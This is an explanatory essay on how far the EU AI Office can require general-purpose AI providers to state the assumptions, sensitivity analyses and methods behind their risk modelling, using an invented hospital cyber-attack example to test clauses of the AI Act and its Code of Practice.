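# What the EU AI Office can require of AI providers' risk modelling

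## The duty to model systemic risks and what a risk model contains

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate the large-scale harm those models could cause. (General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can do many different kinds of task.) The Act calls these companies providers, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises them. Part of a provider's assessment is risk modelling, which means working out the pathways by which a model could lead to harm. If a provider submits a few pages of prose about how its model might help criminals attack a hospital's computers, and concludes that the risk is acceptable, can the AI Office require more?

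The AI Office might ask providers for four things. The least demanding is a narrative, a prose account of how harm could occur. The Office might also ask a provider to list its assumptions, or to change them and report how far the conclusion moves, which risk analysts call a sensitivity analysis. Or it might prescribe a specific method that every provider has to use. What it can require depends first on whom the law covers and what the law obliges them to do.

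### Which models the duty covers

The duty to assess systemic risks applies only to general-purpose AI "models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (the European Commission's online copy, with amendments up to 27 July 2026), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which roughly means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a scientific panel of independent experts alerts it.

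Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion single steps of arithmetic). A provider can contest the presumption, but the Commission's guidelines require it to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

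It is not settled how many companies this duty covers. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. The statement appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter* published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act. The experts also warned that the threshold might soon catch far more than the frontier models, with estimates of hundreds of models above it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it. A year later it was still 10^25. The number of providers affects what the AI Office can ask for, because a small team can go through the assumptions of a handful of providers line by line but probably can't do so for hundreds of models.

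### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55(1) puts four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. Risk modelling belongs to the second duty, in point (b), which requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from developing the model, from placing it on the EU market or from its use. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

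A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, can spread at scale along the chain of products built on them, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

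Point (b) does not mention risk modelling or specify a method. Point (a) requires model evaluations under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the legislators set no such standard for the risk assessment in point (b). If Article 55 were the only relevant text, a provider could argue fairly convincingly that a careful narrative is an assessment.

AI providers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk, and "the Code" below means that chapter. Companies that sign it (signatories) commit, among other things, to using risk modelling methods that are at least state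 of the art. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety and security chapter as a whole, of which risk modelling is a small part, sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

Signing a code of practice gives a provider a way to demonstrate that it complies with the law, which still applies in full. Article 55(2) allows this until a harmonised standard (a European standard made at the Commission's request) is published. None exists for these models. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate.

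Most of the large Western developers have signed the code of practice. The Commission's list has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter covers risk modelling, so its commitments there are the same as the other signatories'. Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and no large Chinese developer appears on the list. If a model from one of these non-signatories falls in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office has to start from Article 55 itself and from whatever alternative means of compliance the provider offers.

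The list also overstates how many companies the duty binds. Several signatories are small firms, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to sign the safety and security chapter even if it neither develops nor intends to develop a model with systemic risk.

Providers have owed the duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not formally investigate them, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. Until then, the Office may find that one of these older models is used by Europeans every day and has no adequate risk model, without the provider being in breach.

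The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a press report that one question was how the two companies had changed their risk assessment in response to the incidents. To judge their answers, the Office needs to know what the assessment contained before the changes.

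### A risk model with its assumptions on the table

Suppose a provider assesses a new model for cyber offence. This example and its figures are invented, but the subject is current. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors the stability of the financial system as a whole, issued a formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026). The warning attributes to these models an increase in both the probability and the severity of cyber incidents with systemic impact.

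The provider starts from a risk scenario, a situation in which the harm might occur. For example, criminals might use the model to write software that shuts down the computer network of a hospital or a port. The provider then breaks the scenario into steps and assigns a number to each.

- There are 200 attempts a year.
- The chance that an attempt gets past the model's safeguards is 0.3.
- Once past them, the chance of building a working attack is 0.1.
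- The chance that a working attack reaches its target is 0.05.
- Each success costs EUR 50 million.

Of the 200 attempts, 60 get past the safeguards. Six of those lead to a working attack, and 0.3 of an attack, on average, reaches its target in a year. That is one success every three years or so. At EUR 50 million each, the expected loss is EUR 15 million a year:

200 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 × EUR 50 million = EUR 15 million

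The Code calls the chain of steps the risk model. Assigning a probability and a severity to the harm is a separate step, called risk estimation. The two are easy to confuse because a worked example needs both. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code, an estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a provider could write "low" where the provider in this example wrote 0.1. It would still have a risk model showing the step at which someone has to build a working attack, and a reviewer could still ask what "low" is based on.

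The risk model also rests on assumptions beyond its five figures. Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the 0.1 has to describe people who have already got past the safeguards, and they are likely to be more skilled than the average user. If the provider got its 0.1 by testing average users, the figure is too low for this step. The 200 attempts are also an uncertain assumption, because a more capable AI model may attract more attackers. Finally, the chain covers only attackers who have to get past the safeguards. Criminals with a stolen copy of the AI model, stripped of its safeguards, would skip that first step. Its probability would then be 1, and the same 200 attempts would cost EUR 50 million a year instead of EUR 15 million.

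This gives the AI Office something to ask about, though it doesn't make the provider's figure wrong. For example, a reviewer who sees "0.1, from a test with average users" knows which document to request next.

### What a sensitivity analysis adds

Some of the figures will have better evidence behind them than others. Suppose the provider has tested its safeguards heavily and is confident that the chance of getting past them is between 0.2 and 0.4. It knows much less about the next step, building a working attack, where anything from 0.05 to 0.4 seems possible. The provider then varies one figure at a time and holds the others fixed.

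| Figure that changes | Successes a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | EUR 15 million |
| Getting past safeguards: 0.2 | 0.2 | EUR 10 million |
| Getting past safeguards: 0.4 | 0.4 | EUR 20 million |
| Building a working attack: 0.05 | 0.15 | EUR 7.5 million |
| Building a working attack: 0.4 | 1.2 | EUR 60 million |

The model multiplies its figures together, so doubling any one of them doubles the estimated loss. The two steps differ only in how uncertain the provider is about them. Its estimates span a factor of two for the safeguards and a factor of eight for building an attack.

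Whether this matters depends on the provider's criteria for acceptable risk, which signatories define and justify themselves under the Code. Suppose this provider accepts an expected loss of up to EUR 30 million a year. Its central estimate of EUR 15 million is half that limit. But the expected loss exceeds the limit if the chance of building a working attack is above 0.2, which is well inside the range the provider considers possible.

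The turning point also shifts with the other figures. If the safeguards are as weak as the provider fears (0.4), the conclusion already reverses at 0.15. If they are as strong as it hopes (0.2), the conclusion holds up to 0.3. This matters for the safety margins that the Code also requires signatories to build in, which must allow for the limits of their own testing, among other things. Testers may, for instance, fail to draw out everything a model can do, which makes the measured chance too low. A margin of a factor of two more than covers the uncertainty about the safeguards but is far too small for the uncertainty about the attack.

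The AI Office therefore only has to check whether the provider's evidence rules out a chance above 0.2, rather than establish that the true chance is 0.1, which may be impossible. Suppose the 0.1 comes from a trial in which two of 20 people built a working attack using an unguarded version of the model. That is weak evidence, because if the true chance were 0.2, a trial of this size would still produce two or fewer successes about one time in five. Twenty successes among 200 people would be much stronger evidence, since a result that low would be very unlikely if the true chance were 0.2. The Office could therefore ask for a larger trial and explain why this step needs one and the safeguards do not.

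### What a named method would and would not fix

The provider in the example has in effect used an event tree, a safety engineering method in which an analyst follows a chain of events and multiplies the probabilities along it. The AI Office might want to require event trees from every provider because they would make risk models easier to compare. If two providers break the same scenario into the same steps, a reviewer can see that one puts the chance of building a working attack at 0.05 and the other at 0.4, and can ask both why. A prescribed method could also specify which ways of gaining access to the model a provider has to consider, including through a stolen copy.

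Requiring a particular method would not improve the quality of the figures. A provider that draws a faultless event tree, assigns the second step a probability of 0.05 without giving a reason and reports an expected loss of EUR 7.5 million has followed the method. The AI Office would know less about that provider's model than about one built with a home-made method whose inputs were all explained. Of the possible demands, this one also has the least visible basis in the texts. Jan and Charbel point out in *A call for better risk modelling* that the Code often refers to "state-of-the-art" and "appropriate" methods where it could have mandated specific practices. They see this as an opportunity, because researchers and civil society can raise the standard for companies by improving the state of the art. For a regulator, it means that the standard depends on how far the field has developed.

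### The same case as a narrative

Now let the provider know everything it knew before, and write it up like this (the text is as invented as the figures):

> Malicious actors may try to use the model to attack critical infrastructure. Our safeguards stop most such attempts. If a user gets past them, building a working attack is still difficult, and most potential targets are well defended. We therefore consider a successful attack unlikely and the remaining risk acceptable.

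Every sentence of this is compatible with the figures above, but also with many others. "Difficult" is a fair word for a step that succeeds one time in twenty, and many people would also use it for one that succeeds four times in ten. The wording would be the same in both cases, although the first gives a loss of EUR 7.5 million a year, which is below the provider's own limit, and the second gives EUR 60 million, which is above it.

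"Unlikely" is worse because it has no unit, such as per attempt or per year. A single attempt in the example succeeds with a probability of 0.0015, or about one in 670, which most people would call unlikely. If there are 200 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26 percent. A reviewer cannot tell which of these probabilities the provider means, and the provider may not have noticed the difference.

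The prose version also omits the limit of EUR 30 million, so a reader can't check whether "acceptable" follows from the rest. Nor does it show which assumptions matter most. A reader would naturally worry most about the safeguards, which come first and sound decisive, although they are the step the provider can best support. If the next model is twice as good at writing attack software, the loss in the version with figures doubles to EUR 30 million, exactly at the limit, and someone has to make a decision. The prose version can still say "remains difficult", so it doesn't prompt that decision.

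Several civil society groups made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about evaluation results. A claim can be verified only if it is definite enough that evidence could show it to be false. An evaluation that put the chance of building a working attack at 0.25 would overturn the conclusion of the risk model above, but it is hard to think of a test result that would flatly contradict the narrative.

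A narrative still has some value, because a reviewer can notice that it leaves out the stolen copy or conflicts with the provider's own test results. There is also a reasonable case against figures. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the number 200 is a guess, and it may earn more trust than an honest "we do not know". The provider could keep its prose and still give the AI Office a claim to test. It could admit that it cannot put a probability on the second step, then add that, given its other assumptions, the risk stays acceptable only while no more than one in five of the attempts that get past the safeguards leads to a working attack.

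## What the Code of Practice says a risk model must show

The Code has only one short provision on risk modelling. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the chapter into ten Commitments, each with numbered Measures that set out what a signatory has to do. Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model every systemic risk they have identified, using methods that are at least state of the art. The modelling has to build on the risk scenarios they have already developed and take into account the information they have gathered for the assessment. The Measure doesn't mention assumptions or uncertainty, and it doesn't require signatories to write anything down. On these points the AI Office has to rely on other parts of the Code, which are much more demanding on some of them than on others.

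### Scenarios and pathways

Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and the number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be "appropriate". The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating the risk. Signatories later need these scenarios to test a model for dangerous capabilities, because Appendix 3.2 requires them to be at least as good at drawing out those capabilities as the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. They can't meet this requirement with a scenario that only mentions "malicious actors", because a teenager and a gang that extorts hospitals have very different skills. The AI Office can therefore call such a scenario too vague under the Code's own terms.

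The glossary describes risk modelling as a "structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which the risk might materialise. The final text does not define a pathway, but Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) defined it as "a series of interconnected events, conditions, or factors" that lead to the risk. In the hospital example, the chain from a criminal's first attempt to the network's failure is one pathway, and the stolen copy of the model creates another.

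The meaning of "structured" is less clear. At a minimum, a signatory should be able to show what steps it followed and why it examined these pathways rather than others. An event tree would qualify, and a numbered list of steps in plain words probably would too. A signatory could also argue that a sincere but incomplete attempt might be enough, because the process only has to be "aimed at" specifying pathways.

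The duty to take information into account covers everything the signatory gathers while identifying and analysing the risk, such as research literature, incident data, expert interviews, test results and monitoring after release. Under Measure 2.1 it also covers relevant information that the AI Office communicates to the signatory, directly or in public releases. If the Office tells providers that criminals are trading stolen copies of AI models, a provider that then models cyber offence has to consider this. The provider may still conclude that the pathway is negligible, since it has to consider the information but need not accept it, but it would struggle to justify leaving the pathway out. The Office can therefore influence the content of risk models without prescribing a method.

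*EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, covers a July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and the Code's signatories. The Office discussed how data on the real-world use of models could support risk assessments and complement the tests done before release. The summary doesn't mention any risk modelling method, but a provider that can see how often people try to misuse its model has less excuse for guessing a figure like "200 attempts a year".

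### An estimate can be a single word

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, again with methods that are at least state of the art. They can express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The Measure's examples include the word "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Another example pairs percentages with a range of damage in euros, but signatories do not have to choose it over the others.

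The AI Office can't reject a risk estimate merely because it is in words, even a word as vague as "unlikely". But it can ask what the word is based on, because the Model Report has to contain a justification of the risks as well as the estimates.

### What goes into the Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office their Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Under Measure 7.3(1), the report describes the results of identifying and analysing the risks, along with "any information relevant to understanding them". The listed items include the signatory's assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems, with the uncertainty in those assumptions (point (b)), and the results of risk modelling (point (c)).

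Point (b) is narrower than a general duty to state assumptions, as the five inputs in the hospital example show. The number of attempts is an assumption about use, since the glossary counts use by "other actors", which must include criminals. The chance of getting past the safeguards falls instead under Measure 7.3(2), which requires a description of the limitations of all safety mitigations. The chance of building a working attack comes from a test, and point (e) requires the signatory to report how it ran and scored its tests. The cost of an attack is part of the severity estimate, which point (d) covers.

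The remaining number is the chance that a working attack reaches its target, which depends mainly on how well hospitals defend their networks. No item in the list clearly covers it, so the Office has to rely on the opening words, "any information relevant to understanding" the results. It is hard to see how anyone could understand an estimate of 0.3 successful attacks a year without knowing this number. A provider could reply that point (b) would be superfluous if the opening words already covered every assumption. That would be a good argument in many legal texts, but the Code's glossary defines "including", the word that introduces the list, to mean that the listed items are a minimum and that others also belong.

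Measure 7.2 covers the decision to release. The signatory must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". The second requirement is the closest the Code comes to requiring a sensitivity analysis. The provider in the hospital example could meet it with one sentence stating its one-in-five limit for building a working attack.

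But the provider could also write that the justification would fail if the model gained access to new hacking tools, and say nothing about its own estimates. Measure 7.6 gives that approach some support. It requires signatories to update the report when one of the conditions "has materialised", which fits an outside event better than a mistake in the original assessment, and it deals separately with signs that the assessment is "materially inaccurate". The Office could reasonably answer that a new trial with a result of 0.25 is also an event, and a foreseeable one.

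Point (d) of Measure 7.3(1) requires signatories to make one comparison, between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. For the hospital case, this would be something like EUR 15 million a year with the safeguards and at least EUR 50 million without them. In effect, the provider varies one assumption, but the Code doesn't require it to vary its assumptions about the attackers' skill or the hospitals' defences.

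The full report is due when the model is released, but if the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver it up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must contain the justification and the conditions under which it would fail, but it need not describe the risk modelling. The Office may therefore be unable to check the modelling behind the justification for about three weeks.

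The Model Report also doesn't have to explain why the signatory chose its method. Measure 10.1 covers that instead. It requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions in assessing risk, and of their justifications for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative "process or measure", so that they can show these to the Office on request. This seems to cover the choice of a risk modelling method, because the glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process. A provider might object that the glossary lists methods separately when it defines best practice, but that objection looks weak given the definition of risk modelling.

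A more practical problem is that signatories need not keep this material in one place and may compile it when the Office asks. The Office can find out why a provider chose its method, but the provider may have written the explanation only after the request.

### Where the Code is stricter

Appendix 3.1 requires model evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do or tends to do, to have "high scientific and technical rigour". Their results must be accurate within the test (internal validity), a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside it (external validity), and reproducible by other people. The glossary applies this standard only to model evaluations. The ways it lists to demonstrate internal validity include re-running an evaluation under different conditions and varying individual parts of it, such as the strength of the safeguards. This is more or less a sensitivity analysis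 of the test, not of the risk model that uses the test's result.

In the hospital example, the 0.1 came from a trial in which 20 people tried to build an attack with the model's help. The Code lists such trials ("human uplift studies") as a type of model evaluation, and it lists large enough samples as a sign of internal validity. The Office can therefore challenge the trial under an explicit standard. The Office has no comparable standard for the 200 attempts a year, although that number affects the estimated loss just as much.

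The difference partly follows the Act, since Article 55 mentions standardised protocols only for evaluations. The drafters also doubted that the field was mature, and in the third draft they called the state of the art in systemic risk assessment "under-developed".

The Code also sets a stricter rule for forecasts. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to estimate, in its Framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. (A risk tier is a level of risk that the signatory defines, mainly in terms of what a model can do.) The signatory has to support these dates with justifications, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties", and this requirement is not limited to assumptions about use and integration. A provider therefore has to explain all the main assumptions behind its view of when a model might become dangerous, while the express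 rule on how a dangerous model would cause harm covers only some of the assumptions involved.

Measure 4.1 brings uncertainty into the release decision through a safety margin, which must take into account uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessment and the effectiveness of mitigations. The Code's examples include the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a provider whose earlier estimates were too low by half should allow for that. The Model Report must give details of the margin. To choose a sensible margin, a provider needs some idea of how wrong its result could be, and the obvious way to find out is to vary the assumptions.

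Providers can avoid this for the four risks that the Code always requires signatories to assess, which include cyber offence. They have to define their tiers for these risks in terms of capabilities, but adding risk estimates is optional. A provider can therefore build its margin into the capability test, for instance by acting once a model completes half of the hacking tasks that would seriously worry its experts, without ever calculating what the margin means in expected harm. The EUR 30 million limit in the hospital example would be optional. The provider would still have to consider its risk modelling when deciding whether to release the model, but the Measure doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

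### What changed between March and July 2025

In the third draft, risk modelling was one suggested way to develop scenarios, and the drafters noted that the suggested methods were useful but not mandatory. Four months later, risk modelling was compulsory, even though many of the surrounding requirements had become looser.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
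| Risk modelling | A suggested method | Compulsory for each identified risk, with methods at least state of the art |
| Scenarios | At least one per risk, with its pathways and sources | An "appropriate" number and level of detail |
| Estimates | In figures where possible and appropriate | In figures, words or a mixture |
| Uncertainty in the Model Report | Limitations and uncertainties of the whole risk assessment | Uncertainties and assumptions about use and integration |
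| Reasons for the estimates | Justification of every decision in the estimation process | Justification of the estimated risks; reasons for choosing methods available on request |

The row on uncertainty matters most to the AI Office. Under the March wording, it could have relied on an express clause to ask about hospitals' defences. Now it has to argue that the general words at the start of Measure 7.3(1) cover such questions.

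The rules on how much detail a Model Report must contain weakened in stages. The first draft of the Code required the report to match what the company used internally for the decision in question. According to the drafters' notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), some respondents found this onerous and feared it would damage internal decision-making, for example because legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters dropped the requirement, so the risk model the AI Office reads need not be the one managers used when they approved the release. The second draft instead required enough detail for the Office to assess the signatory's methods. By the following March, the report only had to let the Office understand how the signatory had carried out its assessment. The final Measures contain neither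 of these later requirements.

The third draft also dropped the numerical indicators proposed in the second, such as the percentage of a company's documented departures from rigour that came with an assessment of their effect on the results. The drafters explained in several places that such indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could score well without doing the work well. A company could likewise follow a prescribed risk modelling method without modelling its risks well.

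The final definition also omits a provision from the third draft that allowed the AI Office to confirm in guidance that a method was state of the art.

### Does silence leave the choice to the provider?

A provider that wants to show as little as possible can argue from what the Code leaves out. The drafters required assumptions for forecasts and rigour for evaluations, so they could have written similar requirements for risk modelling, but they did not. They also removed a clause on the uncertainties of the whole assessment. Recital (f) accepts that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge" and favours alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A drafting plan in the third draft promised that providers would have "a clear understanding of how to meet Measures". A company could fairly complain if the Office later read unwritten duties into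 the text.

This argument is strong for methods but weaker for assumptions, which the Code addresses in general terms by requiring the Model Report to contain whatever is relevant to understanding the results. The removal of the March clause is also weaker evidence than it seems. The drafts came with notes on what had changed and often why, but the final text has none, so a reader can't tell whether the drafters rejected the clause or thought the general wording already covered it.

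The Code also doesn't replace the Act. A preamble to the third draft stated that providers remain responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks even where the Code has no specific Measure. The final chapter omits that sentence, but its objectives still state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 of the Act may therefore apply where the Code has a gap.

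The AI Office's best reply is recital (i), in which signatories recognise that every Commitment and Measure should be read in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and that this purposive interpretation is particularly important because AI develops so fast. Under Commitment 3, one purpose of risk analysis is to help the signatory determine whether a risk is acceptable. One of the Code's objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess whether signatories comply. A risk model with hidden assumptions is of little use for either purpose. The Office therefore has good reason to interpret "structured", "appropriate" or "relevant to understanding" as requiring signatories to state their assumptions.

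Measure 3.4 plainly allows estimates in words, and its purpose doesn't turn that into a duty to give figures. The purpose doesn't favour one method over another either, since event trees, structured expert panels and several other techniques could all help a company decide whether a risk is acceptable. Sensitivity analysis is the difficult case. A company that has no idea whether its conclusion would still hold if an assumption were wrong hasn't assessed the risk properly, and the Office can fairly hold that against it. But it is harder to argue that the company must give the Office a table in which it varies every input in turn.

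Signatories "commit" to the Commitments but only "recognise" what is in the recitals. A recital can help clarify what a Measure means, but it is a poor basis for a duty that no Measure contains. Recital (i) states that the chapter has to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the Office could settle some of these questions in advance.

### Less detail for smaller risks and smaller companies

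Under recital (c), the degree of scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documentation, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. This is sensible but partly circular, because the provider's own assessment determines how large the risk appears. If the provider in the hospital example puts the chance of building an attack at 0.05 instead of 0.4, its estimate of the expected loss is lower, which gives it a reason to write a shorter report with less detail about why it chose 0.05.

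The third draft partly addressed this problem. Its version of the recital called for more thorough measures both where the risk was higher and where there was greater uncertainty about what a model could do. The final recital mentions only the risk. Recital (a) still offers some protection, because it allows a less advanced method where that method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, and a provider can hardly claim that if its conclusion depends on an unexplained figure of 0.05.

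A signatory can reuse an existing risk model for a new AI model if the pathways and assumptions still fit. It normally has to send the Office an updated Model Report on its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

Under a separate concession in Commitment 7, small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps (the next size up) may give less detail in their Model Reports, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. The third draft defined small and medium-sized enterprises as those with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover below EUR 50 million or a balance sheet below EUR 43 million. Under that draft, a company belonging to a larger group might have to count the group's figures as well.

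Small companies may describe the results of their risk modelling more briefly in the report, but Measure 3.3 does not exempt them from the modelling itself. A start-up with a model in the systemic-risk class must still model its risks with methods that are at least state of the art, and the Office can ask why it chose those methods.

### How firmly the Code supports each demand

The invented narrative about the hospital attack meets some of the Code's expectations. It roughly follows a pathway from the attempt through the safeguards to a well-defended target, and "unlikely" is an acceptable way to express a probability. But it lacks the severity estimate that Measure 3.4 requires. It also leaves out how many people might misuse the model, a safety margin, what would overturn its conclusion, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The AI Office could return it to the provider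 on any of these grounds without asking for figures. The provider could fix it entirely in prose, but the revised version would be more than a narrative because it would set out its steps, assumptions and uncertainties.

| What the AI Office might demand | Clauses that support it | How firmly | Best counter-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrative | Measures 2.2 and 3.3, with the glossary's definition of risk modelling | Firmly. Some account of the pathways is compulsory, and the Office can ask for more than a bare narrative | The process only has to be "aimed at" specifying pathways, and detail is proportionate to the risk |
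| Explicit assumptions | Measure 7.3(1)(b) for use and integration; the opening words of Measure 7.3(1) for the rest | Firmly for use and integration, fairly firmly for other assumptions | The express clause stops at use and integration, and the drafters removed a broader one |
| A sensitivity analysis | Measure 7.2(2) on failure conditions; Measure 4.1 on the safety margin; Measure 7.3(1)(d) on risk with and without mitigations | In part. The Office can insist on these three items, but probably not on a test of every assumption | The failure conditions are outside events, and a provider can set its margin in terms of capabilities |
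| A named method | Measure 3.3(1), "at least state-of-the-art" methods | Weakly. The Office can ask for reasons for the choice under Measure 10.1, but the Code names no method | If experts came to regard one method as clearly the most advanced, "at least state-of-the-art" could amount to requiring it |

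## What "state of the art" means as a legal standard

Measure 3.3 requires signatories to use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art, but it doesn't prescribe a particular method. What the AI Office can demand therefore depends on which methods fall below that standard and who decides whether they do.

### Why common practice is not enough

The glossary that Samwald and colleagues attached to the Code ranks methods at three levels. The lowest is best practice, which means whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at the time. The next is the state of the art, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Above that are "more innovative" methods. A method at any level can be "appropriate" if it suits its purpose.

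A provider therefore can't defend its risk model by showing that its competitors do the same. If every signatory modelled cyber offence in two pages of prose and believed that nobody could do better, that would be best practice by definition. It would still fall short of Measure 3.3 if researchers had developed something better. The standard is lower for the scenarios on which the risk model builds, because Measure 2.2 only requires "appropriate" ones.

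It makes more sense to read "forefront" in the definition as the best methods available, whether or not providers have accepted them. The drafters can hardly have meant the definition literally, because it would then require methods that go beyond best practice. If every provider adopted a better method, that method would become best practice, and the providers would fall out of compliance.

The definition of the state of the art, unlike that of best practice, doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to settle competing claims about what qualifies. They argue that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, should decide. In a 2026 summary of their memo, the think tank The Future Society explains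 that anyone could advance the state of the art with a robust claim, such as one that has survived peer review or that other researchers have reproduced.

This is only a proposal, but it fits the text well. If providers' acceptance determined what counts as the state of the art, the term would mean the same as best practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's reliance on self-regulation could dilute the constraints on providers by giving them wide discretion. The proposal would also limit this problem.

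### When a simpler or different method will do

Recital (a) makes an exception for less advanced methods that "conclusively" rule out a risk, which makes sense for easy cases. If an AI model can't write working software, a simple test will show it, and the provider doesn't need to model attacks on hospitals in detail.

The exception is much harder to use once a model has some relevant ability. Suppose none of the 20 people in the hospital example's trial had built a working attack. If the true success rate were 14 percent, a trial of this size would still produce no successes about one time in 20. With the other figures unchanged, that rate would mean an expected loss of EUR 21 million a year. The provider might accept that, since its limit is EUR 30 million, but it would not have conclusively ruled out the risk. The trial also doesn't test pathways that the provider didn't think of.

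The exception may not apply to risk modelling. Recital (a) concerns "appropriate" measures, but Measure 3.3 doesn't use that word and requires state-of-the-art methods without qualification. A court would probably still accept the exception, because the recital expressly mentions less advanced methods and the AI Office would gain little by insisting on a sophisticated model of a risk that doesn't exist.

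Under recital (f), a more efficient alternative counts as advancing the state of the art if the provider demonstrates that its outcomes are at least as safe. This is hard to demonstrate for risk modelling because the harms are rare. In the hospital example, the provider expects 0.3 successful attacks a year. If that estimate is right and attacks are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 74 percent. If the true rate is four times as high, the chance is still about 30 percent. A year without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the provider's method works.

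The earlier steps offer better evidence. The provider's model predicts that 60 attempts a year will get past the safeguards, and its monitoring may find 55 or 200. A provider that wants to rely on recital (f) could commit to such predictions in advance and report how they turned out. Monitoring will miss some attempts, so a low count would support the method less than a high count would undermine it.

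### The Act's own standard

These rules come from the Code, which is voluntary. In the Act, Article 55 applies the phrase "state of the art" only to the "standardised protocols and tools" for model evaluations in point (1)(a). Point (1)(b), the basis for risk modelling, omits it. A policy brief by the think tank interface describes the Act as requiring developers to use "state-of-the-art" measures, which is too broad for risk modelling.

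The omission looks deliberate. In the text as amended in July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, the phrase also appears in the rules on updating the thresholds for systemic risk and on respecting copyright holders' wishes. The legislators evidently knew how to use it, and they amended the Act without adding it to point (b). The best counter-argument is that nobody can properly assess a risk while ignoring what experts know about assessing it. That would rule out obsolete methods, but it wouldn't require providers to use the most advanced ones from current research.

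A signatory that uses a weak method breaks a commitment under the Code but does not automatically breach the Act. It can no longer rely on the Code to show that its risk modelling complies, so the AI Office has to consider whether the assessment satisfies point (b) anyway. The signatory may have nothing else prepared, because it chose to demonstrate compliance through the Code.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has not promised to use state-of-the-art risk modelling. If one of its models is classed as posing systemic risk, the provider must show that its alternative means of compliance are "adequate". The Office can compare these with the Code, but the provider can argue that a method may be adequate without being the most advanced. It can't argue this about its model evaluations, because the Act requires those to reflect the state of the art.

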